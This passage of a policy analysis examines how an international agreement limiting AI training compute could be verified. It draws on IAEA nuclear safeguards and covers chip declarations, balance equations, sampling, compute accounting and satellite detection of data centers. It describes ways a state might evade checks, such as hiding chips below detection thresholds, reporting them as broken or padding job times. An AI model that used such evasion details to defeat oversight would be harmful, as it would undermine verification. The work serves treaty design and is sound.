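The first path is the shortest because the building, power supply and chips are already in place. The operator only has to run the wrong job, so verifiers do not get the four chances they had in the uranium example. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that verifiers have to confirm that each declared job was what the operator said it was, which they could do by rerunning part of it. They also have to confirm that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did, perhaps by comparing the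 total with the data center's power use.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical layers work only where verifiers already know the location of the chips, whereas a whistleblower could reveal a violation on any of the four paths. Many of the technical devices do not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

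Diverted chips and undeclared chips both end up in a hidden site that needs power, cooling and staff. The IAEA's rule is to favor objectives that cover several paths, so finding such sites should rank high. Chip registers would help earlier, by showing that a state should have more chips than it declares.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, provide a useful check on this list. They divide the verification of hardware limits into three sub-problems, each with its own test of success:

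- Preventing escape from the control regime succeeds if no monitored facility violates the agreement.
- Preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition succeeds if all new chips above the threshold enter monitored facilities.
- Detecting hidden capacity succeeds if verifiers find all existing chips above the threshold and bring them under monitoring.

The table includes old stock because of the last test. A list limited to trade and domestic production would miss chips that a state bought legally before the agreement and never declared. The check also works in the other direction, because compute abroad does not fit neatly into any of the three sub-problems. If the foreign data center is monitored, the task is to prevent escape, but nobody monitors the site if the host country has stayed outside the agreement. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the draft by Scher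 and colleagues limits cloud access for states outside the agreement.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity will fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can still count and monitor the chips in a known facility when a violation needs only a few of them, but a small hidden site looks like any other building. The argument is convincing for hidden sites but weaker for misuse of declared ones, because Koopmanschap and Barten treat close monitoring as sufficient and propose cutting the power to the whole facility if it fails. That would stop a violation, but it would also stop all the permitted work, which neither the United States nor China would accept lightly.

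### How much compute would matter

Nuclear inspectors know that 8 kilograms of missing plutonium is serious. The closest equivalent for AI is the number of chips that could finish a forbidden training run in the time available:

chips = FLOP / (speed × utilization × time)

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice, and time is the length of the run in seconds. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 with a maximum speed of 989 trillion operations per second performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

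Choosing the FLOP figure is much harder. The outright bans in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare start anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. The upper end is close to the largest training runs so far. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, put the largest run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that training at least one model from 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

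| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days | H100s needed for two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | 400 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,500 | 4,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | 40,000 |

Even for a fixed run, the number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete 10²⁷ FLOP in two years, half the number in the table. Parshall assumes the same utilization but 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed.

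The two-year limit comes from a calculation of the longest run worth starting. If chips, algorithms and budgets are improving quickly, a developer who starts later will overtake one who started early on worse equipment. Parshall gets 740 days by assuming that an agreement has already slowed this progress greatly. At today's pace, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months, and doing 10²⁷ FLOP in that time would require about 210,000 H100s at the table's speed. An agreement that slowed progress would therefore also make long runs on small hidden clusters more worthwhile.

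Missing chips can do more forbidden work every day, while 8 kilograms of missing plutonium is still 8 kilograms a year later. The timeliness goal for AI would therefore have to depend on how many chips a state could misuse and on the agreement's compute threshold. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, a declared data center with 10,000 H100s could exceed the limit in three days, and one with 100,000 could do it in seven hours. Monthly inspections would be almost useless, so monitoring would have to be continuous. If an advance-notice agreement set its threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP, the same 100,000 chips would need almost ten months to reach it, and inspectors who came every few months would have a reasonable chance of catching the run before it finished.

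### The threshold shrinks every year

Unlike the significant quantity of plutonium, any compute figure shrinks as algorithms and training data improve. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold fall each year. This is close to an estimate from 231 language models, cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance in initial training halved every 8.4 months. More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gets 16-fold or 60-fold from the same data, depending on how it combines the trends, and forecasts about 20-fold over the following year.

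The next table shows how many H100s a 90-day run would need to match what 10²⁷ FLOP could achieve when an agreement began.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | At the start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 325,000 | 163,000 | 81,000 | 41,000 |
| Threefold | 325,000 | 108,000 | 36,000 | 12,000 |
| Tenfold | 325,000 | 33,000 | 3,300 | 330 |

Satellites can reliably find data centers of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, if nobody is trying to hide them. A run like this would drop below that size in about five years at the slowest rate, a little over three at the middle rate and 18 months at the fastest.

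These rates are very uncertain. Epoch AI explains that developers often do not disclose their compute use, and that models soon score too highly on any one test for it to track progress over many years. Some evidence also suggests that the table exaggerates the danger from small runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) concludes that many of the measured gains may come from larger training runs instead of a steady flow of new ideas. In one comparison, a newer model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds at the frontier, a state with a small cluster would benefit less from better algorithms than a company with a huge one. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a billionth of the run in the table, so a verifier could not safely rely on them.

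A verification body would have to keep lowering its threshold or accept that the rules would permit more capable models each year. A lower threshold would cover more sites and owners. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that compute limits would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

For this reason, the draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or that would undermine verification. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Nuclear safeguards have no equivalent. Research restrictions would be hard to verify even with few researchers, and harder if AI systems did much of the research. An advance-notice agreement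 without such restrictions would need a procedure for revising its threshold, probably every year.

### Paths that chip counts cannot reveal

Every way of making a nuclear weapon requires nuclear material, so the IAEA can build its analysis around that material. But a state can obtain a capable AI model without a large training run, most simply by stealing one. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, and a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The owner still has the original after a theft, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A state also cannot prove that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves copies on many machines.

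A state can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which retained 97 percent of the original model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation uses chips, but possibly too few to reach a reporting threshold. Chip monitors would see a small, permitted run, while the company that owned the larger model might notice unusual traffic from a customer.

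New methods could make a threshold obsolete with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Some models also perform better when they use more compute on each answer, and a limit on training does not cover that compute. This is less worrying for now because, as Barnett points out, reaching dangerous abilities this way may take a large cluster, which verifiers would already be monitoring.

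Compute only roughly indicates an AI model's ability, even when nobody is hiding anything. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, despite using more data in its initial training than any earlier model, was not considered markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Plutonium is more predictable, because a second significant quantity is about as useful to a bomb maker as the first.

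These gaps matter less for an advance-notice agreement, under which states promise only to give warning before large training runs. A state that stole a model would not have broken that promise, though its rival would still worry. The gaps are much more serious for the cap, which is meant to keep dangerous systems from existing anywhere. Barnett thinks the best protection is to stop before anyone trains such a system, so that there is nothing to steal. If one already existed, verifiers would have to monitor every cluster able to run it, even those with only a few chips.

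## Declaring chips and data centers, and checking the declarations

Verifiers cannot tell whether chips are missing or misused until a state declares which chips it has. The declarations that states make to the IAEA are a useful model because inspectors can use many of the entries to check other information. For example, an import report is also evidence about the country that sold the goods.

### What states declare to the IAEA

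Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state reports its nuclear material plant by plant. According to the IAEA safeguards glossary, operators divide their plants into material balance areas, zones where staff can measure everything that enters or leaves. The operators keep a ledger of every change, including imports, shipments to other plants, plutonium produced in a reactor, and material lost or discarded. The state reports these changes along with its regular count of the material, and inspectors compare the count with the ledger.

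States also give the IAEA design information about each plant, which the agency uses to draw the boundaries of the material balance areas and choose where to take measurements. Where possible, it picks boundaries it can monitor with cameras and seals, because material could otherwise leave without being recorded. If one step in the process is commercially sensitive, the state can ask for a separate area around it, so that inspectors measure what goes in and comes out without studying the step itself. Under the IAEA's model agreement, inspectors can visit the plant to confirm that it matches the declared design.

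The additional protocol extends these declarations to the rest of the nuclear industry. It reaches from uranium mines to nuclear waste (Congressional Research Service, 2017) and also covers research, manufacturing and exports. It includes research because engineers can develop some equipment, such as centrifuges for enriching uranium, to an advanced level before putting any uranium in it.

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) suggests that a state deciding whether to report a research project ask whether the work would have a direct application if it succeeded, and whether that application would help develop one of the listed nuclear processes. For example, a state should report a study of chemical reaction rates for use in reprocessing spent fuel, but not similar chemistry for recovering a medical isotope.

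The state has to report research that it funds, licenses or controls, even abroad. It only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report other private research, and only if the work is sensitive, such as enrichment or reprocessing. An AI agreement that copied this rule would have its weakest reporting requirements for private companies, which do most of the leading research.

Two annexes to the protocol cover manufacturing and trade. According to *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), from VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, the manufacturing annex concentrates on chokepoints in nuclear fuel production, and states must report the scale of operations at each location. The trade annex lists equipment and materials whose exports states must report. The version of the protocol for European Union states without nuclear weapons, *Additional Protocol to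 the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, requires the identity and quantity of each export and where the buyer intends to use it. States also describe their general plans for nuclear development over the next ten years.

*Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), gives the deadlines. The first declaration is due within 180 days after the protocol takes effect, updates by May 15 each year, and export reports every quarter. A state with nothing to report must declare that too, so the IAEA can tell an empty entry from a forgotten one. Each entry has its own reference number, which lets the IAEA ask an importing state to confirm a particular export that another state declared.

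Some states go beyond these obligations through the IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme. According to Krawec, they can report additional information such as shipping routes, trade in uranium ore concentrates, and transactions too small for compulsory reporting. States can also report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year, which lets the agency follow up sooner.

### A draft declaration for AI

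The table sketches what a state's declaration of its AI chips could contain if it followed the nuclear forms.

| Field | What the state would declare | What verifiers could check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type and count | Model, number and serial numbers of the chips in each building, including spares | Counts on site; manufacturers' production and sales records |
| Owner | Legal owner, joint-venture partners and main customers | Company accounts, contracts and cloud companies' records |
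| Site | Address, floor plans and the rooms that hold chips | Visits, building permits and satellite images |
| Power and cooling capacity | Grid connection, on-site generators and cooling equipment | Utility records, meter readings and the equipment itself |
| Network | Links among chips, between buildings and to the outside | Inspection of cables and switches; traffic measurements |
| Construction plans | New sites and expansions, with expected capacity and opening dates | Permits, requests for grid connections and chip orders |
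| Purchases and transfers | Every purchase, sale, export and disposal, with the other party's name | The other party's declaration; customs records |
| Large training runs | Developer, dates, chips used and total FLOP | Chip logs, power use and repeated samples of the work |

States should declare their chips by model rather than as a total in H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues convert chips to H100-equivalents by their speed on 16-bit numbers, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses 8-bit speed where a chip supports it. Two honest governments could therefore report different totals for identical data centers. If they reported models and serial numbers, the verification body could do the conversion itself.

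The owner field needs to list customers as well, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the chips they use and get their computing from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI notes that a data center's developer or outside investors may also own part of the equipment. In September 2026, it began publishing separate estimates of chip use by five leading developers (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

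Power capacity is a helpful but crude check on the declared number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, gives 14 megawatts for the same number of H100s at 700 watts each. With that much uncertainty, electricity records could show that a site held twice its declared number of chips, but not that it held 10 percent more.

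Checks of design information would work better for data centers if they began during construction. Inspectors could see the power lines, cooling pipes and network cables before walls and equipment covered them, and decide which doors needed cameras. On later visits, they would look for changes. If a building had enough power and cooling for 50,000 chips but its operator had declared only 20,000, the operator might be waiting for a delivery. In that case, the construction plans and purchase records should confirm it.

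The IAEA checks transfers by matching each shipment one party reports with the receipt the other reports, and it sends states the results twice a year. Public trade data already allow a rough version of this check for AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, customs figures on servers do not include serial numbers, so an investigator can use them to decide where to look but not to identify the missing chips.

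Updating the register annually would be too slow. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so the register could omit much of a country's stock within months of each update. Monthly reports of transfers would be more useful, and companies already keep the sales records needed to produce them.

Krawec proposes a longer hardware inventory than this one, which would also list circuit boards, memory, storage, cooling systems and the processors that support the AI chips. Krawec rates its feasibility as low and that of voluntary reporting as medium. Under voluntary reporting, companies could add summaries of their compute use or details of outside audits to what they already publish.

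Voluntary reports would help test forms and agree on definitions, but they would be poor evidence of compliance because a government with a secret cluster would leave it out. The IAEA's voluntary reporting scheme also supplements declarations that states are required to make, whereas an AI scheme would have no mandatory declarations to supplement.

### The balance equation

Once the IAEA has a plant's declarations, it can check whether they add up:

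unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − removals − closing inventory

The IAEA expects no difference between a facility's records and its physical inventory if the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies. Any difference means that somebody made a mistake or an item is missing. Plants that process powders, liquids or gases almost always have a difference, because their measurements are imperfect and some material stays in the equipment.

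The agency has published the standard errors it expects at different types of plant, based on operating experience. They range from 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment to 25 percent for waste storage, with plutonium reprocessing at 1 percent. If a reprocessing plant handled 1,000 kilograms of plutonium in a year, an error of 1 percent would be 10 kilograms, more than the 8 kilograms in a significant quantity.

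Inspectors therefore need a rule for deciding when a gap is too large to be measurement error. They traditionally compare the gap with two or three times its standard error (sigma). A three-sigma rule produces fewer false alarms than a two-sigma rule but misses more real losses.

The same calculation is possible for chips. The figures in this example are purely illustrative.

| Term | Chips | Standard error | Error in chips |
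|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| Plus receipts | 600,000 | 3% | 18,000 |
| Minus removals | 150,000 | 10% | 15,000 |
| Minus closing inventory | 1,420,000 | 0.5% | 7,100 |
| Unaccounted for | 30,000 | | about 32,000 |

If the four errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 32,000 chips. The gap of 30,000 is smaller than that, so it is not evidence of cheating. A two-sigma alarm would go off only if the gap reached about 63,000, but 40,000 H100s are enough to complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in two years. If the errors are normally distributed and the state has hidden 40,000 chips, the alarm will go off only about 23 percent of the time.

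A state could also manipulate the balance. In one method the IAEA watches for, an operator takes material without falsifying the records and hopes that measurement error will hide the loss. In another, the operator falsifies the records, and inspectors can find the loss only by measuring the containers themselves. An operator can also account for missing material by exaggerating how much went to waste. The easiest excuse for missing chips would be breakage. A state missing 40,000 chips could report that they had failed and gone to a scrapyard. Verifiers could prevent this by accepting the removal of chips from the inventory only if they had seen them destroyed or another state had confirmed receiving them.

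Better records would make the balance much more useful. Suppose manufacturers' serial numbers reduced the error in receipts to 0.2 percent, and confirmed transfers and disposals reduced the error in removals to 1 percent. Suppose also that the previous year's verified count gave the opening inventory to within 0.5 percent. The combined error would fall to about 8,900 chips and the alarm level to about 18,000. The alarm would then detect 40,000 missing chips more than 99 percent of the time.

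That would suit an advance-notice agreement with a high threshold, but not the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues. About 325 H100s could exceed the cap in 90 days, and the error in the closing inventory alone is still 7,100. To enforce the cap, verifiers would have to track individual chips by serial number and investigate every missing one, as the IAEA does with fuel assemblies.

### New chips and old ones

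Tracking individual chips is realistic because each one remains a single object that people can label, count and recognize later. Staff at a reprocessing plant can't realistically follow plutonium this way, because it spends much of its time dissolved in acid and they have to work out the amount from samples. Errors in accounting for chips come from poor records and hidden chips, not from any physical limit on counting.

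Advanced chips also depend on very few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to fast memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data center. Under their proposal, a factory would have to stop production if inspectors could not track its output.

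*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends concentrating on chips rather than data centers. The chips have to come from a factory even if developers learn to spread a training run over many buildings or inspectors fail to find a secret one.

Factory tracking would have to include China, because the United States could not verify China's chip balance from the records of American and Taiwanese companies alone. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Feith, in a paper on the Hudson Institute's website, cites estimates from the Institute for Progress of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei (the B300 is a newer and faster Nvidia chip than the H100), compared with 6.89 million for the United States. But even 62,000 of them would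 be more than enough for a large secret training run.

The existing stock is much harder to track because nobody registered the chips when they left the factory. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78 percent) had a known owner. (Epoch AI's own totals suggest that these figures are in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips.) Of the rest, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese companies as a group, and 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

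Even when the owner is known, the number of chips it owns is usually an estimate. Epoch AI converts the revenue that chip companies report into numbers of chips, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia discloses that its largest four or five customers account for about half of its data center revenue, but not how much each one bought. Epoch AI bases each customer's share on analysts' estimates and checks some of the shares against companies' capital spending. The data do not include unsold stock or the country where the chips are.

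In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) puts the excess at around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total. The error, made in good faith by a careful public project, was 25 times the 40,000 H100s that would matter for a 10²⁷ FLOP run. Verifiers can start from sales estimates, but they will need owners' purchase records and physical counts before they can accuse anyone.

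Smuggling makes the starting point less certain, especially for China. CNAS (2025), a research group in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a similar central estimate for that year, 169,000, with a range of 66,000 to 440,000.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. It used two methods, which gave similar results. One added up known cases of chips that left legal supply chains, then allowed for undetected ones by assuming that journalists and investigators had found between 10 and 80 percent of the total. The other estimated how many sellers operated in China and how much each sold. Both depend on a few reported cases and a lot of judgment.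 If verifiers relied on legal sales, their opening inventory would be far too low, and the balance might show no gap even if China hid hundreds of thousands of chips.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembles a chip balance. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that any chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did. Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, describes a web of owners that may have ties to China. Outside researchers have to work from scattered documents, but an inspector with access to delivery records and warehouses might resolve the discrepancy in a few weeks.

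The first full count would be especially important because it would be the opening inventory for the next year. If a state hid 50,000 chips before that count and nobody noticed, every later balance could show nothing missing. Chips made before the count should become a smaller share of the world's compute as companies buy more and faster ones, but any hidden chips would still work, and better algorithms would let a state do more with them. This is a strong reason to start registering new chips before governments agree on what limits to set.

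### Counting chips in a declared data center

Inspectors could begin counting declared chips almost immediately. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work suggests that current technology would be enough for them to visit data centers, examine chips for tampering and install cameras, if governments gave them access.

They would not have to examine every chip. The IAEA uses a formula to decide how many items to check:

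sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the smallest number that would have to be missing or false to matter, and β is the chance of failing to select any of them. If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of failure at a site with 100,000 declared chips, they would need to check 300 at random to detect that 1,000 are missing. They would need to check 918 to detect 325 missing chips, and about 17,000 to detect 16, the size of the smallest cluster that Scher and colleagues want to control.

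Random checks therefore detect a large diversion efficiently, but not a tiny one. The formula also assumes that inspectors always recognize a missing or false item. Nuclear inspectors use different methods to find empty containers and containers missing only a little material. In a data center, a state might leave an empty server case in place, remove half of a server's chips, or put a slower chip under a faster chip's label. Inspectors could detect all three by opening the selected servers and running a short speed test. They would also need cameras or seals to stop the operator from moving the same chips between buildings during the count.

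### Checking how declared chips are used

A correct count does not show what the chips are doing, so Scher and Thiergart propose compute accounting to check this. The data center records what its chips do, verifiers test the record, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

How complete the record has to be depends on the agreement. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40 percent utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000 of them, so the operator would have to account for about 97 percent of the chip-hours to rule out one such run. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 700 million chip-hours, more than 30 times what the site can supply in 90 days. Under an advance-notice agreement with that threshold, verifiers would only need to worry about the site if it worked with other sites or spent years on the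 run.

The simplest way to test a record is to rerun part of the work. If 1 percent of the recorded pieces were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one false piece about 95 percent of the time. But neither the United States nor China would want to run its developers' code on the other's computers, so the method needs a data center that both trust not to leak the code or data. Baker and colleagues add that researchers still need better ways to detect code and data designed to fool this test, and to deal with AI programs that produce slightly different results each time they run.

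Verifiers could look for undeclared work by comparing the declared jobs with power use, but they would need to know how efficiently each job could have run. Otherwise, an operator could claim that a 60-hour job took 100 hours and use the other 40 for secret training. Estimating this efficiency for a new type of model on a new type of chip is still an unsolved problem.

Network measurements could help distinguish training from ordinary use, because chips training a large model together must exchange much more data than chips answering text questions send out. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. This limit looks more practical than identifying each job from its power use, because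 it does not require access to any code. It would be less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication, and it would not stop a small training run within one group.

The next table combines the assessments of Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart and MIRI, which date from 2024 to 2026.

| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, counts and cameras | Declared chips are present and have not left | Usable almost at once if governments allow access |
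| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Staff know of no violation | Usable with little preparation, but reliability is uncertain |
| Activity logs | What the operator claims the chips did | Operators can keep logs now, but current chips cannot guarantee that they are honest |
| Network speed limits | Chips cannot easily join a large training run | Probably possible with small changes to existing equipment |
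| Repeated samples of work | Recorded jobs really took place | Needs trusted computing sites and better tests for false code and data |
| Network taps and power sensors | The record includes all the work | Needs new or adapted devices and better methods of analysis |
| Secure processors attached to chips | The chips' activity matches the declaration | One design could be ready for existing chips after less than two years of work |
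| Location checks by the chips themselves | A chip is roughly where the state declared it | Needs stronger protection against tampering |

The last method would measure how long a chip took to answer signals from several computers around the world. A chip in Singapore cannot answer a computer in London as quickly as a chip in Paris can. But each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and a well-equipped government might be able to extract the key and use it to make another device answer in the chip's place.

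Most of these methods need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An inspector who can examine a data center's cables at any time has less need for a perfect network sensor. This could help in a crisis, when both governments urgently want an agreement, but in ordinary times the need for so much access would make an agreement harder to reach.

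When IAEA analysts learn of an unexplained purchase, they can often find an innocent explanation in the results of routine checks. For its first few years, an AI verification body would have chip counts but only weak evidence of what the chips were doing, so it could explain much less of the puzzling information it received. That would be tolerable under an advance-notice agreement with a high threshold. Under the cap, a large declared data center could break the rules within days, so the methods for checking how chips are used would have to work from the start.

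## Finding undeclared data centers from open sources, satellites and power data

Inspectors can count chips and check what the chips are used for only at sites they know about. To find other sites, they could start with information that anyone can collect without the state's permission, such as news reports, company documents and satellite images. Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites, but only if the state hands over the records.

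### How the IAEA collects open sources

Since the mid-1990s, the IAEA has saved public information about states' nuclear activities in an internal database, the Open Source Information System (OSIS). According to *OSIS 2.0* (2018), a conference abstract, staff at first did most of the work by hand. They searched the web, printed pages as PDF files and ran scripts to upload them.

Software now does most of the collecting. As Krawec describes it, OSIS searches the web for a list of keywords about nuclear materials, technologies and the steps of the fuel cycle. It saves matching news reports, government publications, company announcements, scientific articles and social media posts, along with photos, video and audio. New items arrive twice a day. The software tags each one with the country, facility, publisher and stage of the fuel cycle, and uses AI to rank items by their likely relevance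 to safeguards.

Analysts then confirm or discard each item and correct wrong tags. Each analyst keeps the entries for certain countries up to date, which takes five minutes to an hour a day. In the annual review of a state, analysts use the saved items to check whether the state's declarations and the inspectors' findings are consistent with all the other information. For example, a local newspaper article about a new building at a reactor site should match the design the state declared.

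Open sources, unlike states' accounting reports, do not arrive in a fixed format. The IAEA faces an overwhelming and growing amount of material in many languages, from sources that vary widely in reliability (Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki, 2016). Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude (2024), in *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges*, describe machine learning that helps identify relevant items. But specialists at a January 2025 workshop, which the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* summarizes, concluded that AI could not replace the agency's analysts or recommend conclusions about states.

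### An open-source database for AI

Krawec proposes a public database of the same kind for AI. It would collect model announcements, research papers, company disclosures, patents, social media posts and shipping information on computing hardware, and tag them by country, company, model and type of chip. Krawec rates its feasibility as high because all this material is already public, so a funded group of researchers could start without a treaty, and probably faster than a government or an international organization.

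Krawec accepts that the database would be incomplete. It would contain nothing about a cluster that an intelligence service bought secretly and put in an existing building, and little about what any data center was computing. It would cover companies' big projects best, because companies advertise them, and secret government projects worst, even though those matter most.

The database would also be harder to use than OSIS. An IAEA analyst can compare a news item with a state's declaration, but no state declares its AI chips, so an analyst tracking those chips would mostly compare public sources with one another. Krawec therefore recommends combining open sources with voluntary disclosures and with measurements or inspections by outsiders.

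Still, the database is worth building before any agreement exists, because companies take down web pages and local governments may stop publishing permits once the subject becomes sensitive. An archive started now would help verifiers check a state's first declaration.

### How Epoch AI finds data centers

Epoch AI already does much of this work for large data centers. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a public map of 13 American sites. Koopmanschap and Barten calculated that the sites on an early version held about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but that figure is now out of date. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the 86 sites then covered held 44 percent of global AI compute. By December 3, Epoch AI's estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent chance that the true share was between 30 and 79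 percent. A recent version lists 96 sites, whose computing equipment can draw 15.1 gigawatts.

Most searches begin with a company announcement, a news story or another database. If these give only a county or a city, Epoch AI's researchers look through satellite images of the area. In Madison County, Mississippi, they recognized several Amazon buildings because the buildings resembled an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for one of Meta's.

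Three features help analysts tell a data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Permits add details that images cannot show. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application often lists the number and capacity of the generators, the number of buildings planned, and the owner's name.

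Epoch AI then estimates the power available to the computing equipment from the cooling:

computing power supply = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, for example, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what they calculated from the water flow in a permit. To estimate the number of chips from the power, they work out which chips the owner probably had when the building opened, then divide the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment.

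Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power supply to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually have between 71 and 140. This accuracy is enough to show that a large data center exists and roughly how big it is, but not to check a declared number of chips. Errors can be much larger. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

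Verifiers can also use satellite images to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with press releases from its developer, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but a verifier who relied on the press release would have thought construction was months further along than it was.

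Aerial photographs taken in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, where the company had permission for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. The photographs revealed a problem only because the permit was public and someone could fly over the site.

### How small a site satellites can pick out

A verifier looking for an undeclared data center would have no press release to start from. The Federation of American Scientists considers commercial satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, but better for following construction at a known location. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more analysts, but they also have to choose which buildings in a country to examine closely.

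Koopmanschap and Barten put the minimum size for reliable satellite detection of a data center at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, the cooling equipment starts to look like that of other buildings.

| Site | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Unusual on a building of only about 2,000 square meters |
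| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-meter container; 43 percent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

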